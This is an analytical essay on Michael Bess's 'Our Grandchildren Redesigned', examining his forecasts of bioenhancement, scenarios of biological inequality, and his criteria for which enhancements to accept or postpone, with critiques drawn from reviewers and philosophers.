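# Michael Bess's "Our Grandchildren Redesigned": its argument, scenarios and reception

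## The book and its method of forecasting

In *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* (2015), Vanderbilt University historian Michael Bess forecasts that bioenhancement technologies will remake human bodies and minds by about the middle of this century. Bioenhancement means using a drug, a device or a genetic change to give people traits or abilities that nobody would otherwise expect them to have. Bess wants everyone to have access to moderate enhancements and society to postpone radical ones.

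Bess earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1989 and has taught at Vanderbilt ever since, according to *Long May We Run* (Kuryla, 2016), an interview with him. He specializes in twentieth- and twenty-first-century Europe and in how technological change affects society and culture. His earlier books dealt with peace activists of the nuclear age, French environmentalism and the moral dilemmas of the Second World War. He was working on *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* by 2008, when he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, according to Vanderbilt University's *Two Vanderbilt professors awarded Guggenheim Fellowships* (2008). The National Human Genome Research Institute also supported the research. In Pacific Standard's *It’s the Future, Jim, But Not As We Know It*, a profile from about 2009, he was still planning two volumes, the first a science-fiction novel set in 2088.

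*Our Grandchildren Redesigned* is a single book that includes short pieces of fiction. Beacon Press published it in the United States in October 2015, and Icon Books published a British edition, *Make Way for the Superhumans*, in July 2016. Its nineteen chapters are divided into four parts, "Humans Redesigned", "Justice", "Identity" and "Choices". Only about the first 70 pages cover the technology, according to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book. The rest is about what people might do with it, including who gets enhanced, what happens to marriage when people live to 160, and which modifications to hold back. Bess put sixteen appendices online, on topics ranging from gene therapy techniques to the concept of human dignity.

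### The three premises

Bess opens with three premises about the convergence of several technologies into a general capacity to engineer human bodies and minds: "It's almost certainly going to happen", "It will bring both opportunity and peril", and "Its impact will be radical". The law professor J. B. Ruhl, a friend and Vanderbilt colleague of Bess, quotes them in his review, *A Legal Futurism Treasure Chest* (2016).

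Bess's argument depends most on the first premise, which he supports mainly by describing people's motives. Enhancement comes out of medicine. Researchers develop tools to heal the sick, hardly anyone wants to stop them, and the tools also work on the healthy. Competition, commercial interest and the wish to see one's children do well then spread their use. Despite the "almost certainly" in the premise, Bess rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops on its own and society can only adapt. In a 2016 interview with Vox, excerpted on Afflictor's *Michael Bess* page, he compared the technology to a river that people may be unable to stop but can still channel. The premise therefore covers only whether enhancement arrives in some form, not which enhancements arrive or on what terms.

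Bess also argues that this transformation will happen faster than earlier ones. The moves from stone to metal tools and from hunting and gathering to farming took centuries or longer, so people had time to develop new values and habits. In *A Historian’s Take on the Future*, Bess (2015) writes that this one will take "four or five decades, a century at most". He concludes that society is dangerously unprepared, which he calls a central argument of the book.

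Bess's contrast between slow changes in the past and a fast one to come is a little too simple. He includes the replacement of muscle by mechanical power among the slow changes, but a weaver whose trade collapsed within one working life did not have centuries to adjust. He also compares the coming change, in sweep and rapidity, to that of computers, cell phones and the web, which societies absorbed, well or badly, over a few decades. Speed alone therefore can't make this case unusual. The argument has to depend on the other feature Bess says is new, that the technology directly changes its users, including the judgment they would need to decide what to do about it.

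### Drugs, devices and genes

Bess describes three routes to enhancement and expects them to mature in a definite order. Drugs come first because they are already in use. They alter the body's chemistry, as Prozac does by affecting how nerve cells take back serotonin, a chemical messenger involved in mood. The pills that students and office workers now take to concentrate began as treatments for narcolepsy, restlessness or poor attention, and Bess thinks enhancements usually start this way.

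The next category is bioelectronic devices, which connect electrical or computing equipment directly to the brain or the senses. A brain-machine interface can let a paralyzed person operate a computer by thought, and Bess sees no technical reason why the same equipment could not let a healthy person operate a car or a robot. Other devices would sharpen the senses, support memory, or monitor and adjust states of mind. In *Welcome to the Future*, written in 2016, Bess expected significant breakthroughs in these devices within 10 to 20 years.

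Bess expects major genetic interventions to arrive last, perhaps in 20 years or more. Their appeal is that they could change people deeply. He cites mice that learned better after a researcher raised the activity of a single gene, and infers that genetic changes might eventually affect emotion, cognition and character in people too, though he says nobody should expect this soon.

Much of the genetic modification Bess imagines would be epigenetic, meaning that it would change which genes are active without changing the DNA sequence. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and the body constantly switches many of them on and off. In a passage from the book that a reader quotes on LibraryThing's *Michael Bess Reseñas* page, he compares two epigenetic mechanisms to volume knobs. DNA methylation turns a gene down by attaching small chemical groups to the DNA, and histone acetylation turns a gene up by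 attaching other groups to the proteins that DNA winds around.

Bess gives several reasons for preferring epigenetic modification to germline modification, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants can inherit the result. The body's system for regulating genes already responds to its surroundings, so an intervention would act on something that changes easily. A person could have the treatment at any age, then refine it, reverse it or replace it with a better version. Adults could also make the decision for themselves, whereas germline changes are made once, around conception, when the person who will live with them has no say.

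The argument about consent seems right to me as far as it goes, but the one about ease is shakier.

Gene regulation that responds readily to diet or stress may also gradually revert after treatment, and a drug would have to reach the right genes in the right cells. Some genes have their effect in childhood, so increasing the activity of a growth gene in a forty-year-old will not lengthen their legs. Bess concedes that the science is too young to predict how effective it will become.

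Bess groups four more fields as "wild cards" in a chapter of their own: nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), artificial intelligence, robotics, and synthetic biology (the design of new biological parts and organisms).

### What counts as an enhancement

Bess doubts that anyone can define enhancement cleanly. In *Appendix A*, he offers a broad working definition: an intervention meant to modify a person's traits, adding qualities or capabilities that one would not otherwise expect that person to have. He then identifies three ways such interventions differ.

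- **Degree.** A zinc lozenge for the immune system sits at one end, and a package with infrared vision and perfect photographic recall at the other.
- **Mode.** An intervention can strengthen a trait the person has, add one that other people have (perfect pitch for the tone-deaf), or add one that no human has ever had, such as skin that photosynthesizes.
- **Relative effect.** Steroids help a weightlifter beat other weightlifters. A drug that makes someone calmer is worth having whatever the neighbors take. Many enhancements do both.

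The last distinction matters for any policy of equal access, because if everybody takes a purely competitive enhancement, they all pay for the drug and their ranking does not change.

Bess draws these distinctions because some advocates don't. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Henry Greely and colleagues put cognitive drugs and brain chips in the same general category as education and good health habits. Bess favors freer access to such drugs, with some ambivalence, but he thinks this is a bad argument for it. He remarks that a Boeing 747 and a pogo stick are different kinds of thing, even though both get a person off the ground.

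Bess is just as wary of the distinction many opponents of enhancement rely on between treating an illness and improving a healthy person. In his example, two ten-year-old boys, Johnny and Billy, ask a doctor for growth hormone. Both will grow to five feet three inches without it. Johnny lacks the hormone because of an earlier brain tumor, while Billy has normal hormone levels and short parents. A doctor who follows the distinction would treat only Johnny, which Bess calls unfair and unreasonable because both boys face the same stigma and lost opportunities.

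The case shows that the cause of a condition can be a poor guide to how much someone would gain from help. It does not show that the doctor owes Billy the hormone, since refusing both boys would also treat them equally, and a defender of the line between therapy and enhancement could say that medicine's first duty is to repair damage. Bess's own definition of enhancement is also ambiguous here, because whether Johnny's injections count as one depends on whether "expected" height means the height expected before the tumor or after it.

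Bess also considers "normal" an unreliable baseline. He cites the political scientist James Flynn's finding that someone with an average IQ score of 100 in 1918 would have scored only 75 on the test of 1978. But he still distinguishes treatment from enhancement in clear cases, such as mending a broken arm versus installing one that can throw a bocce ball 300 yards. The unclear cases matter most for the forecast, because a society cannot easily fund a treatment and keep out an enhancement when the same injection can serve as both. This is a good reason to take the first premise seriously.

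### Layers of time, and fiction

Historians seldom forecast, but they do separate fast changes from slow ones, and Bess's method borrows this practice. According to a reader on LibraryThing, the first chapter sorts processes into long structural (50 years or more), short structural (20 to 50 years) and "conjunctural" (1 to 20 years). Technologies tend to change faster and less predictably than institutions and attitudes. The internet, for example, became a major historical phenomenon in less than 20 years, while racial prejudice and class conflict evolve much more slowly.

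Bess concludes from this that forecasters should predict the general patterns of the century and not try to say too exactly which technologies will exist in which decade. He calls breaking this rule "pulling a Rutherford", after Ernest Rutherford, who founded nuclear physics and dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy a dozen or so years before Hiroshima. The layers also support the claim about unpreparedness better than the comparison with the Stone Age does, because if laws and habits change over 50 years and devices over 15, the laws will lag behind the devices.

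Bess sometimes breaks his rule by predicting when technologies will arrive, as when he writes "within the next 10 to 20 years" or puts the three routes in order. His own method gives the least reason to trust these parts of the forecast.

Most chapters open with a short fictional scene from the future. Bess had tried something similar in his book on French environmentalism, where one chapter imagined the country that the Greens' policies might produce. The scenes are meant to correct what he calls the "Jetsons fallacy", after the 1960s cartoon about a family in 2062 who have new gadgets but are otherwise exactly like the show's viewers. In a 2017 talk covered in Business Insider's *A historian says all of sci-fi shares the same major flaw*, Bess added that when films do show modified humans, they show a single modified individual, not a modified population. He made an exception for Aldous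 Huxley's *Brave New World*.

To write a scene, an author has to fill in details that a list of technologies leaves out, such as who is in the room, who is paying and who is jealous. Ruhl found that the vignettes let a reader feel the effects personally. But the vignettes are not evidence that those effects will occur. Every detail that makes a scene more vivid also makes it less likely to happen exactly that way, though it can easily make the scene feel more likely to a reader.

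A reviewer of the British edition made the more basic objection that Bess looks for reasons why certain past forecasts came true, when the forecasters may simply have been lucky. If enough people guess, somebody will be right, and their reasoning will look shrewd afterwards. To tell skill from luck, one would have to find the people who reasoned in the same way and count how many were wrong. This objection applies less to Rutherford's mistake than to any successful forecast, because a single case is enough to show that deep expertise does not protect a forecaster from error.

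If the reviewer is right, Bess has no way to pick the technologies that will succeed, and "almost certainly" is too strong for any particular device. The sorting by pace remains useful because it is based on how quickly institutions have changed, not on anyone's record of prediction. The scenarios also remain useful if they are read as conditionals. A legislature can ask what it would owe workers who refuse enhancement if enhancement became common, without knowing whether the brain-machine interface will arrive in 2035 or 2070.

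## Bess's scenarios of daily life and biological inequality

### A job interview in 2058

Bess (2015) sets one of his scenarios at a job interview in 2058. The narrator, Cathy, is 24, has just left college with good grades, and is applying for her first real job, as a lab technician at a large pharmaceutical company. She is a "non-mod", Bess's name for someone who refuses major enhancements. The other applicant, Gillian, looks about the same age but is 38 and has the kind of enhancement package many middle-class families use.

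Gillian can concentrate for eight hours with a short break for lunch, while Cathy tires and needs easier work by the end of the day. Gillian runs seven experiments at once and keeps each one's statistics separate in her head. Cathy can manage two, and makes costly mistakes when she tries more. Gillian operates the lab's robots through a brain-machine interface, but Cathy's handheld computer can't control some of them, so she has to call in a specialist. Gillian hasn't been sick in years, whereas Cathy has a cold and a splitting headache on the day of the interview.

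Bess argues that a two-tier economy could form without any prejudice. An employer who picks the better worker will pick Gillian, and if all employers do the same, non-mods will be left competing with robots for menial work. He thinks only compulsory hiring quotas would prevent this.

Bess makes the comparison a little uneven by giving Gillian previous technical jobs at two companies and strong references, so plenty of employers would prefer her to a new graduate today. But if there were only one vacancy, her seven experiments to Cathy's two would probably get her the job anyway. Across a whole economy, the effect might appear in pay instead, since a lab with spare benches could still hire Cathy at a fraction of Gillian's salary. That would still be a two-tier economy, but a milder one.

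Someone who is 38 in 2058 was born in 2020, when no clinic could have engineered an embryo for these abilities. Gillian must have acquired her package later, from drugs, implants or changes to the activity of her genes, and Cathy could presumably acquire it as well. The interview therefore illustrates the disadvantage of refusing enhancement. It would illustrate Bess's argument about inequality only if Cathy wanted the package and couldn't afford it.

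Bess thinks hard work would not save this second Cathy, which is why the film *Gattaca* disappointed him. Its hero, an unmodified man in a society dominated by the genetically engineered, reaches their level through determination. In his interview with Kuryla, Bess called this "highly implausible" and said he preferred *Limitless*, in which a drug boosts its user's mind so much that nobody else can compete.

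The size of the difference determines who is right. If enhancement raised average IQ by 15 points, about one unenhanced person in six would still score above the enhanced average, and a hero like the one in *Gattaca* would be unremarkable. If it raised the average by 60 points, only about three in 100,000 would. Bess assumes something closer to the second case.

### From expensive treatments to castes

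Purdue University's *Live longer with biotechnology* (2017) quotes Bess calling a wider gap between rich and poor "the most blatant risk" of biotechnology. In the book, he argues that powerful enhancements will be expensive because they will need years of research, animal experiments and clinical trials, so the rich will get them first. Enhanced people will then earn more and buy better enhancements for their children, who will do the same for theirs. After enough generations, he argues, this will produce a caste system. Unlike India's castes, which rested on social status, these would rest on real differences in ability, so ending discrimination would not end them. Bess doubts that citizens of democracies would tolerate this. He thinks a ban on enhancement would fail, so the remaining option is to give everyone access.

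Prices probably will start high. But research and trials are one-time costs, and once a drug's patent expires, other companies can make it cheaply. The philosopher Allen Buchanan adds that a memory drug would help people with poor memories most, so cheap drugs might even narrow natural differences. Jonny Anomaly (2012), in a review of Buchanan's *Beyond Humanity?*, accepts this but doesn't find it fully convincing, because the wealthy could pull ahead faster than old drugs reach the poor. (Anomaly now works for Herasight, a company that helps parents choose among embryos.)

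Kornienko (2025), a philosopher and geneticist in Vienna who cites Bess on inequality, is more hopeful. In *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, Kornienko expects that gene editing might become affordable, as most technologies have. DNA sequencing became affordable in this way. The first human genome took 13 years and $3 billion, and by 2019 a company could sequence one in days for about $1,000, according to Mother Jones (2026). The price of brain implants may not fall in the same way, since each one needs a surgeon and an operating room.

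An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one family earns $200,000 a year and another earns $50,000, and their descendants would earn the same amounts without enhancement. An enhancement package costs $80,000 when it is new and raises a child's future income by 20 percent. Parents will spend up to half a year's income on it. In the first two rows below, a new version comes out every generation and adds another 20 percent. Where prices fall, they halve each generation. The figures give the richer family's income as a multiple of the poorer family's.

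| Invented case | Parents | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages keep improving, prices never fall | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Packages keep improving, old versions get cheaper | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| The package stops improving and gets cheaper | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The top row shows Bess's cycle. In the middle row, the poorer family can eventually afford a version two generations old, so the gap stops growing for a while but doesn't close. The gap returns to its original size only when the technology stops improving for long enough that the poorer family can catch up. Falling prices alone are therefore a weaker answer to Bess than they seem, and Anomaly's worry about speed is reasonable.

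The 20 percent is more than current technology can offer, however. The company Nucleus screens embryos for predicted IQ, among other traits, for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of in vitro fertilization. According to a 2019 article in *Cell*, cited by *Mother Jones*, parents choosing among five embryos could expect a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. Siblings commonly differ by more than that, so a caste system would need much stronger technology.

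Bess also overstates how permanent the castes would be. He writes that the unenhanced would have a handicap "from which no recovery is possible", yet he expects much genetic enhancement to be epigenetic, which adults could receive at any age. Someone born poor who came into money at 30 could buy the treatment. The children of the rich would mostly inherit the money for enhancement rather than the enhancement itself. His claim fits germline changes better, as well as any technology that has to start in childhood. Ruhl also expects some technologies to have to start then.

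Bess also asks whether differently enhanced groups might eventually become separate species. Kornienko finds this very unlikely. Two people already differ at about 3 million DNA base pairs, and a person and a Neanderthal differ at roughly three times as many. Parents would plausibly order far fewer changes than either number. To become separate species, the groups would also have to stop having children together. And parents would want different enhancements, some choosing musical talent and others strength, so the enhanced would not form one uniform population. These arguments don't rule out castes, which require only a large and lasting difference in advantages.

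Democracies already tolerate large differences between rich and poor. Kornienko points out that the richest one percent of Americans live about 12 years longer than the poorest one percent. Bess argues that seeing one's grandchildren condemned to underperform would be harder to accept than being poor. He admits that the American Dream is "largely a myth", but thinks the myth helps people live with inequality and that enhancement would destroy it. If governments then refused access to enhancement, he expects riots and perhaps revolution. This is the least secure part of the argument. People might revolt against a sudden, visible divide, but one that grew by a couple of IQ points per generation would be easy to miss.

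Bess has better grounds for doubting that a ban would work. According to Messerly's (2016) *Review of Michael Bess’, Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, he expects people to turn to black markets or more permissive countries. Haiden's (2022) *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies* likewise argues that competition between states blocks global rules, because states answer to no higher authority. The overlap between treatment and enhancement would make a ban even harder to enforce.

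Embryo editing shows that a ban can still have some effect. The United States, Britain, the European Union and China all prohibit it for reproduction. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 anyway and went to prison, and investors have since put $30 million into Preventive, an embryo-editing startup. But no regulator has approved a therapy that edits embryos. Bans seem to work better on procedures that need a clinic than on pills. Bess's own argument depends on bans working, because he wants society to hold back radical enhancements.

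Even if a total ban would fail, governments would have options other than universal access. They could tax enhancements, subsidize only some of them, or weaken the patents that keep them expensive. Buchanan proposes an international institute that would pay companies to develop innovations for the poor and press them to give up some monopoly rights. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane defend the plan in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, arguing that a powerful innovation available only to some creates opportunities for domination. Anomaly calls the plan quixotic. Bess leaves each country to find its own way to provide access, whether through taxes, private insurance, or a mix of subsidies and cheap loans. Israel already provides public access on a small scale by paying for in vitro fertilization and genetic testing for up to two births per family, largely to prevent Tay-Sachs, a fatal disease.

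Philosophers still disagree about the inequality that enhancement might create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), in its revision of November 2026, describes the fear of a "genobility" living above a "genpoor" class. It also describes a common reply, that distributing an enhancement fairly can remove the unfairness, as when the International Olympic Committee gave every team the same advanced swimsuits in Sydney. The entry also stresses that enhancements can involve trade-offs. Faster reflexes, for example, might help a fighter pilot but cause an airline pilot to make mistakes. If most enhancements are like this, enhanced people will not be better off in every respect, although in Bess's telling Gillian's package has no such drawback.

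### The cost of keeping up

Bess expects enhancements to need constant replacement, because each improvement raises the standard of normal performance. He imagines successive versions of people, like those of an operating system: "Humans 95, Humans XP, Humans 7, Humans 10".

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow supposes that enhancements improve about as fast as phones and cameras, so that a body looks dated after five years and badly out of date after ten. People now spend 20 or 30 years near the peak of their powers relative to others. In this "enhanced rat race" they would get two or three years, in their early twenties, before younger people overtook them. Gillian's main rival at the interview in this scenario would be another enhanced applicant, aged 24, with a newer package.

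Public funding would not solve this. Old features get cheaper, but the latest technology always costs about the same, so Sparrow argues that a government would have to upgrade the whole population every few years. Some people could not upgrade at all. Parents can choose or alter an embryo only once, and neural implants may work only if surgeons put them in while the brain is young, as with cochlear implants for children born deaf. Sparrow concludes that it may be rational to prohibit some enhancements, including some that would benefit each user considered individually.

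The seriousness of the problem depends on how quickly enhancements improve. Sparrow concedes that if people had three or four decades before falling behind, life would be close enough to what they now accept. The long clinical trials that Bess gives as a reason for high prices would also slow the upgrade cycle, at least for drugs and implants that need regulatory approval. And the epigenetic treatments Bess favors could be updated in adults. Universal access might then be workable, but it would be a permanent expense, and a pointless one for purely competitive enhancements.

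### People who refuse

Access to enhancement wouldn't help people who don't want it. Bess expects some people to reject it as playing God, and others to reject it because they distrust attempts to improve on evolution or dislike the perfectionism behind them. He suggests that they might withdraw, as the Amish have, into communities with their own schools, businesses and social life, where they would compete mainly with one another. Bess writes that toward the end of this century, people who "look and think and behave like ..." will seem the way the Amish do now.

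The Amish comparison is apt in one way Bess doesn't stress, since Amish churches baptize people only when they are old enough to choose, and a non-mod's children might likewise choose enhancement as adults, if the treatments still worked at that age. Their parents would have made the choice for them about any treatment that had to begin in childhood. The comparison is also a little comforting. Amish communities trade with their neighbors and use modern hospitals, and a non-mod enclave might need its neighbors more, since it would have to buy whatever its members could no longer make competitively.

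Bess also raises the possibility that the two groups could not safely share the same air. He suggests that as people strengthen their immune systems, viruses and bacteria will evolve to get past the new defenses, and the resulting strains could overwhelm anyone without enhanced immunity. Non-mods would then have to accept some immune enhancement, wear biohazard suits or live in sealed communities, perhaps under plastic domes.

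This is conjecture, and there is evidence on both sides. Buchanan argues that better immune systems would also protect the unenhanced, just as vaccination protects the unvaccinated, because people who don't catch a disease don't pass it on. Anomaly reports that on this view the unenhanced could gain nearly as much as the enhanced. Bess's example of drug-resistant microbes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a germ that survives a drug is not necessarily more dangerous to someone who never took the drug. But chicken farming gives Bess some support. The vaccine against Marek's disease, a viral illness of poultry, keeps birds alive without stopping them from spreading the virus, so strains that quickly kill unvaccinated birds can keep circulating. The danger to non-mods would depend on whether immune enhancement prevented infection or only illness.

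### If machines take the jobs

Kuryla noticed a tension in the book. In one part, enhanced people outwork everyone else and create workplace inequalities that nobody can repair. In another, people live to 140 and build up enough wealth to spend their time on whatever they find meaningful. Kuryla asked whether attitudes to work would change.

Bess told Kuryla that automation would probably radically change the economy over the next fifty years. He expected competition to push businesses to automate until machines did most of the useful work. Humans would keep some jobs, such as poet, priest and entrepreneur, but without a new way of sharing the wealth, billions of people could be unemployed. He hoped enhancements might give people new things to do with their free time.

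This answer makes the interview harder to believe. Much of Gillian's advantage comes from tracking data across seven experiments and directing robots by thought. But computers are good at tracking data, and a robot that can run an experiment by itself doesn't need anyone to direct it. Bess's fifty years end in about 2066, so by 2058 the company might not hire either applicant.

It also weakens the caste argument, which depends on enhanced people earning more and spending the money on their children. If machines do most of the work, wealth will go mainly to whoever owns the machines, enhanced or not. Bess could reply that competition for the remaining jobs would be fiercer, so enhancement would matter more to the few people who held them. But most families would then depend on how society divided the machines' output, and a fair division might do more for the second Cathy than a brain-machine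 interface.

### Long lives, shared memories and clever animals

Living longer could widen inequality even if nobody became smarter. Bess asks what healthy lives of 130 or 160 years would do to marriage, work and relations between generations. Money invested at 3 percent above inflation grows nearly eightfold in 70 years, so people who kept their savings invested for an extra 70 years could become very rich without any particular talent. They would also hold on to houses and senior jobs that younger people want. In Sparrow's view, long life also worsens obsolescence, because it adds decades in which a person's enhancements are out of date.

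Another scenario involves a couple, Jed and Francesca, who send each other memories of eating a pastry in Rome and holding their newborn daughter. *“Make Way for the Superhumans” Review* (Moody, 2016) mentions them alongside a real 2013 experiment in which Miguel Nicolelis connected the brains of pairs of rats. When one rat pressed a lever, the signal from its brain led the other to do the same several yards away. Sharing a memory would be much harder than transmitting a lever press, because a memory combines taste, place and feeling in a pattern that probably differs from brain to brain, so a device would have to translate it. If a device ever did this, non-mods would miss out on a form of intimacy as well as on jobs.

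Bess also imagines giving animals greater intelligence, and Moody lists suicidal orangutans with an IQ of 90 among the results. The orangutans never agreed to the change, and Bess objects to germline changes in people on the same grounds. An orangutan with an IQ of 90 would also score higher than about a quarter of humans, so keeping it in a zoo would require a justification.

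## Which enhancements Bess would accept, and which he would postpone

If governments are to give everyone access to enhancements, someone has to choose which ones, and Bess calls his selection the "basic package". It contains better health, vigor and coordination, good looks, sharper thinking, the ability to fine-tune one's emotions at will, and direct links from the brain to machines and other people. It leaves out wings and copying minds into computers. Bess chose these items because they extend things people already value. People would probably want them for that reason, but people also value things that harm them, such as cigarettes, so he needs a separate test of whether an enhancement is good for anyone.

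### Between the two camps

According to Messerly's summary, Bess first sets out the arguments for and against enhancement. Opponents argue that enhancement amounts to playing God, turns human traits into commodities, and takes meaning out of life by rejecting the limits that define humanity. Supporters answer that people have always tried to control themselves and their surroundings, that blind evolution left them with needless suffering, and that trying to become more than they are gives life meaning. Bess traces the debate to the Enlightenment, when Voltaire and Kant thought reason could keep improving people, while Edmund Burke thought human nature was more or less fixed and expected greed and violence to recur. Messerly complains that this history leaves out religion, though Bess expects many non-mods to refuse enhancement for religious reasons.

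Bess calls his position "chastened optimism". He would adopt innovations, but slowly and critically, remembering how earlier ones turned out. In his essay *Viral Frankenstein*, published in The Common Reader, he rejects two simpler policies. The first is to freeze human abilities at their current level. He argues that if people had done that in 1918, they would have prevented the later rise in average IQ. The second is to let everyone choose freely and judge nobody, which would leave society no grounds for objecting to children designed as organ donors, or to a woman who stays home every day stimulating her brain's pleasure centers.

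Bess recommends that people act on their current values, even though they expect to revise them. He compares humanity to a 17-year-old choosing a college, who knows her values will change but must choose anyway. The comparison works best for enhancements that people can undo, as a student can change her major. Nobody can undo a germline modification once a child has been born with it.

Messerly places Bess slightly toward the conservative side and senses more fear than excitement in the book. That seems a fair description of its tone. But Bess would give the whole population access to brain-to-brain communication, so his policy position is conservative only by transhumanist standards.

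### Ten factors and Juan's moods

Bess judges an enhancement by whether it contributes to human flourishing, both for the person who uses it and for a society in which many people do. He takes the idea of flourishing from two fields. Positive psychology, which Martin Seligman and others launched in the 1990s, studies what makes people thrive rather than what goes wrong with them. The capabilities approach began with the economist Amartya Sen, who wanted to measure poverty by what people can actually do. A right to vote, for example, is of little use to people who lack the education and civic conditions to exercise it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum then drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment.

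In *Rationale for List of Ten “Flourishing Factors” in Chapter 6*, Bess describes comparing Nussbaum's list with 24 character strengths catalogued by Seligman and Christopher Peterson. He combined overlapping entries; for example, the psychologists' "humanity" and Nussbaum's "affiliation" became interpersonal connectedness. He gave a new label to anything important that appeared on only one list. He ended up with six factors for individuals (security, dignity, autonomy, personal fulfillment, authenticity and the pursuit of practical wisdom) and four for society (fairness, interpersonal connectedness, civic engagement and transcendence).

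Bess admits that the sorting involved many judgment calls, some of which affect the results. He builds authenticity out of two groups of strengths, wisdom and courage, but also puts both under personal fulfillment, so anyone who counted the factors an enhancement helped would count some benefits twice. Pleasure has no entry of its own, and neither does relief from suffering, except where the suffering counts as ill health.

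That omission matters for Juan, one of the book's fictional characters, who takes tiny doses of drugs for "every subtle change in his mood", as Moody puts it. Bess generally objects that such drugs mechanize the self, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Neil Levy. Good feelings normally come from a person's relationships and struggles, but a pill produces the feeling directly, without the experiences that make it worth having. In *Welcome to the Future*, Bess warns that very fine control over moods could turn people into "emotional puppets".

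This objection, taken literally, also applies to morning coffee. Whether Juan's feelings still respond to his life seems more important than whether a chemical helped cause them. A drug that lifts him out of depression might let him enjoy his daughter's visit, but one that keeps him content through a miserable marriage might stop him from fixing it or leaving.

Some of the ten factors favor the enhancement here, and others count against it. Juan gains autonomy because bad moods no longer catch him off guard, but a dose that dulls worry may also make him less wary of taking the next one. His family may find him easier to live with, although if he medicates his grief within the hour, he won't be much comfort to his sister at a funeral. Civic engagement could suffer, since people often go to council meetings because they are angry. Fairness is barely an issue, because his calm takes nothing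 from anyone else.

Authenticity could count for or against an enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common reply to critics, that someone who chooses a drug after reflection is still shaping himself, as in ordinary self-improvement. It adds that an enhancement would undermine authenticity if it made someone less reflective or easier to manipulate. Whether Juan's habit is authentic therefore depends partly on whether he ever reviews it and whether the drugs leave him able to.

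Bess's yardstick cannot settle the case because he gives the factors no weights or minimum levels. In Nussbaum's theory, by contrast, a society has to bring everyone up to a threshold on each capability, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A rule like that could count against Juan's drugs if he had stopped responding emotionally to other people, however contented he was.

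Without such a rule, the factors work better as a list of questions. Bess (2017), in *Why upgrading your brain could make you less human*, uses them in roughly this way. He tells readers considering an enhancement to ask what friendships they want, what work they find meaningful, and how much room they leave for solitude. These questions may be enough for Juan, but not for a legislature deciding what to permit. Bess has in effect already decided about Juan's drugs, since he includes fine-tuning one's emotions in the basic package. Society would therefore help Juan get the drugs, even though Bess would advise him to take fewer.

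### The morality pill

Bess is stricter about moral enhancement. According to Messerly, he would reject even a pill that made people more inclined to altruism without forcing them to do anything in particular, because he thinks the morality of an act depends largely on the intention behind it, and the pill would tamper with that intention.

Bess explains the theory behind this in *Prerequisites for Meaningful Moral Action*. A moral agent must be able to weigh the consequences of different choices, must have room to choose, and must care about doing right. Biology, upbringing and the immediate situation affect all three, and Bess thinks moral choice requires a balance among these influences. Hormones released in a rage give biology too much influence, a cult's conditioning gives upbringing too much, and a crowd's pressure to conform gives the situation too much.

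But some people are out of balance to begin with. The philosopher Thomas Douglas, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, considers treatments for specific failings such as impulsive aggression or a strong aversion to certain racial groups. A man who hits people before he has had time to think does not weigh consequences. If a drug gave him ten seconds to think, he would better meet Bess's conditions. Bess's theory therefore supports some moral enhancement, and his objection applies best to a drug that makes the decision for its user.

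Messerly would accept even that drug. He suspects that free will is an illusion, and he says he wouldn't mind losing moral meaning if a better world resulted. Psyche's *Let everyone sparkle* is an imagined defense of engineered contentment from 2067. Its narrator takes a similar view and asks whether anyone would let a murder happen out of respect for the murderer's freedom. Nobody would, but the police can stop a murderer without changing what he wants. The narrator also says people's desires match society's "by no accident", which is a good reason to worry about who would decide the dose.

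It is also unclear whether moral enhancements would make the world better, since they can involve trade-offs like any others. A drug that made someone more truthful might lead them to tell the secret police where refugees are hiding. Philosophers also disagree about what moral improvement is. A follower of Hume might want a drug that increased sympathy, while a follower of Kant might care more about the ability to examine one's motives.

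The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for moral enhancement in 2012. They argue that humanity may not survive war, climate change and pandemics unless people become more cooperative, and that making people smarter without making them better could add to the danger. Critics such as John Harris and Robert Sparrow reply that moral enhancement on this scale would take harsh social control, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. The critics have a point, because the people most likely to start a war or release a virus are probably the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu's proposal would therefore require something close to a compulsory program, whereas Douglas's cases require only a willing patient.

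Bess compares Persson and Savulescu to Michael Bloomberg, the New York mayor who tried to restrict the sale of large sugary drinks in 2012. He cites John Stuart Mill's principle against all three, that society may limit a person's liberty only to protect the liberty of others. The principle works better against Bloomberg, because someone who drinks too much soda mainly hurts himself. Mill would let the state restrain a violent man, since he hurts others. Someone who takes the pill voluntarily hasn't lost any liberty to the state. Bess also calls autonomy "an absolute good", although it is one of ten factors in his own yardstick.

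### Three levels, and the case for waiting

Bess sorts enhancements into three levels. Low-level enhancements boost the abilities people have today. Mid-level ones add abilities beyond today's but leave their users recognizably human, and high-level ones would make their users posthuman. Messerly reports that Bess wants limits on both mid- and high-level enhancements, and that society could relax these limits as it adapted to the low-level changes. These limits don't fit neatly with the basic package, which already includes at least one mid-level enhancement, the ability to send a thought straight into another person's brain.

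Bess gives three reasons for postponing the highest level of enhancement. He thinks a radically expanded mind would have a consciousness so unlike the old one that the person would in effect have ended their own life and created someone else. He also fears that posthumans might harm other people, and that a society in which only some people became posthuman might break apart.

The argument about identity is the most doubtful of these. A four-year-old's mind changes enormously by the age of 40, yet nobody thinks the child has died. Gradual change and continuing memories seem to be enough to preserve a person. Bess is more persuasive if by identity he means the commitments that make people who they are. A man who became a genius over a weekend and stopped caring about his children would have suffered a terrible loss, even if he kept all his memories.

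Even if the identity argument succeeds, it does not support delay. If radical expansion would destroy a person in 2060, it would also do so in 2260. Waiting helps only with the other two dangers, by giving people time to learn more about posthumans and institutions time to adapt.

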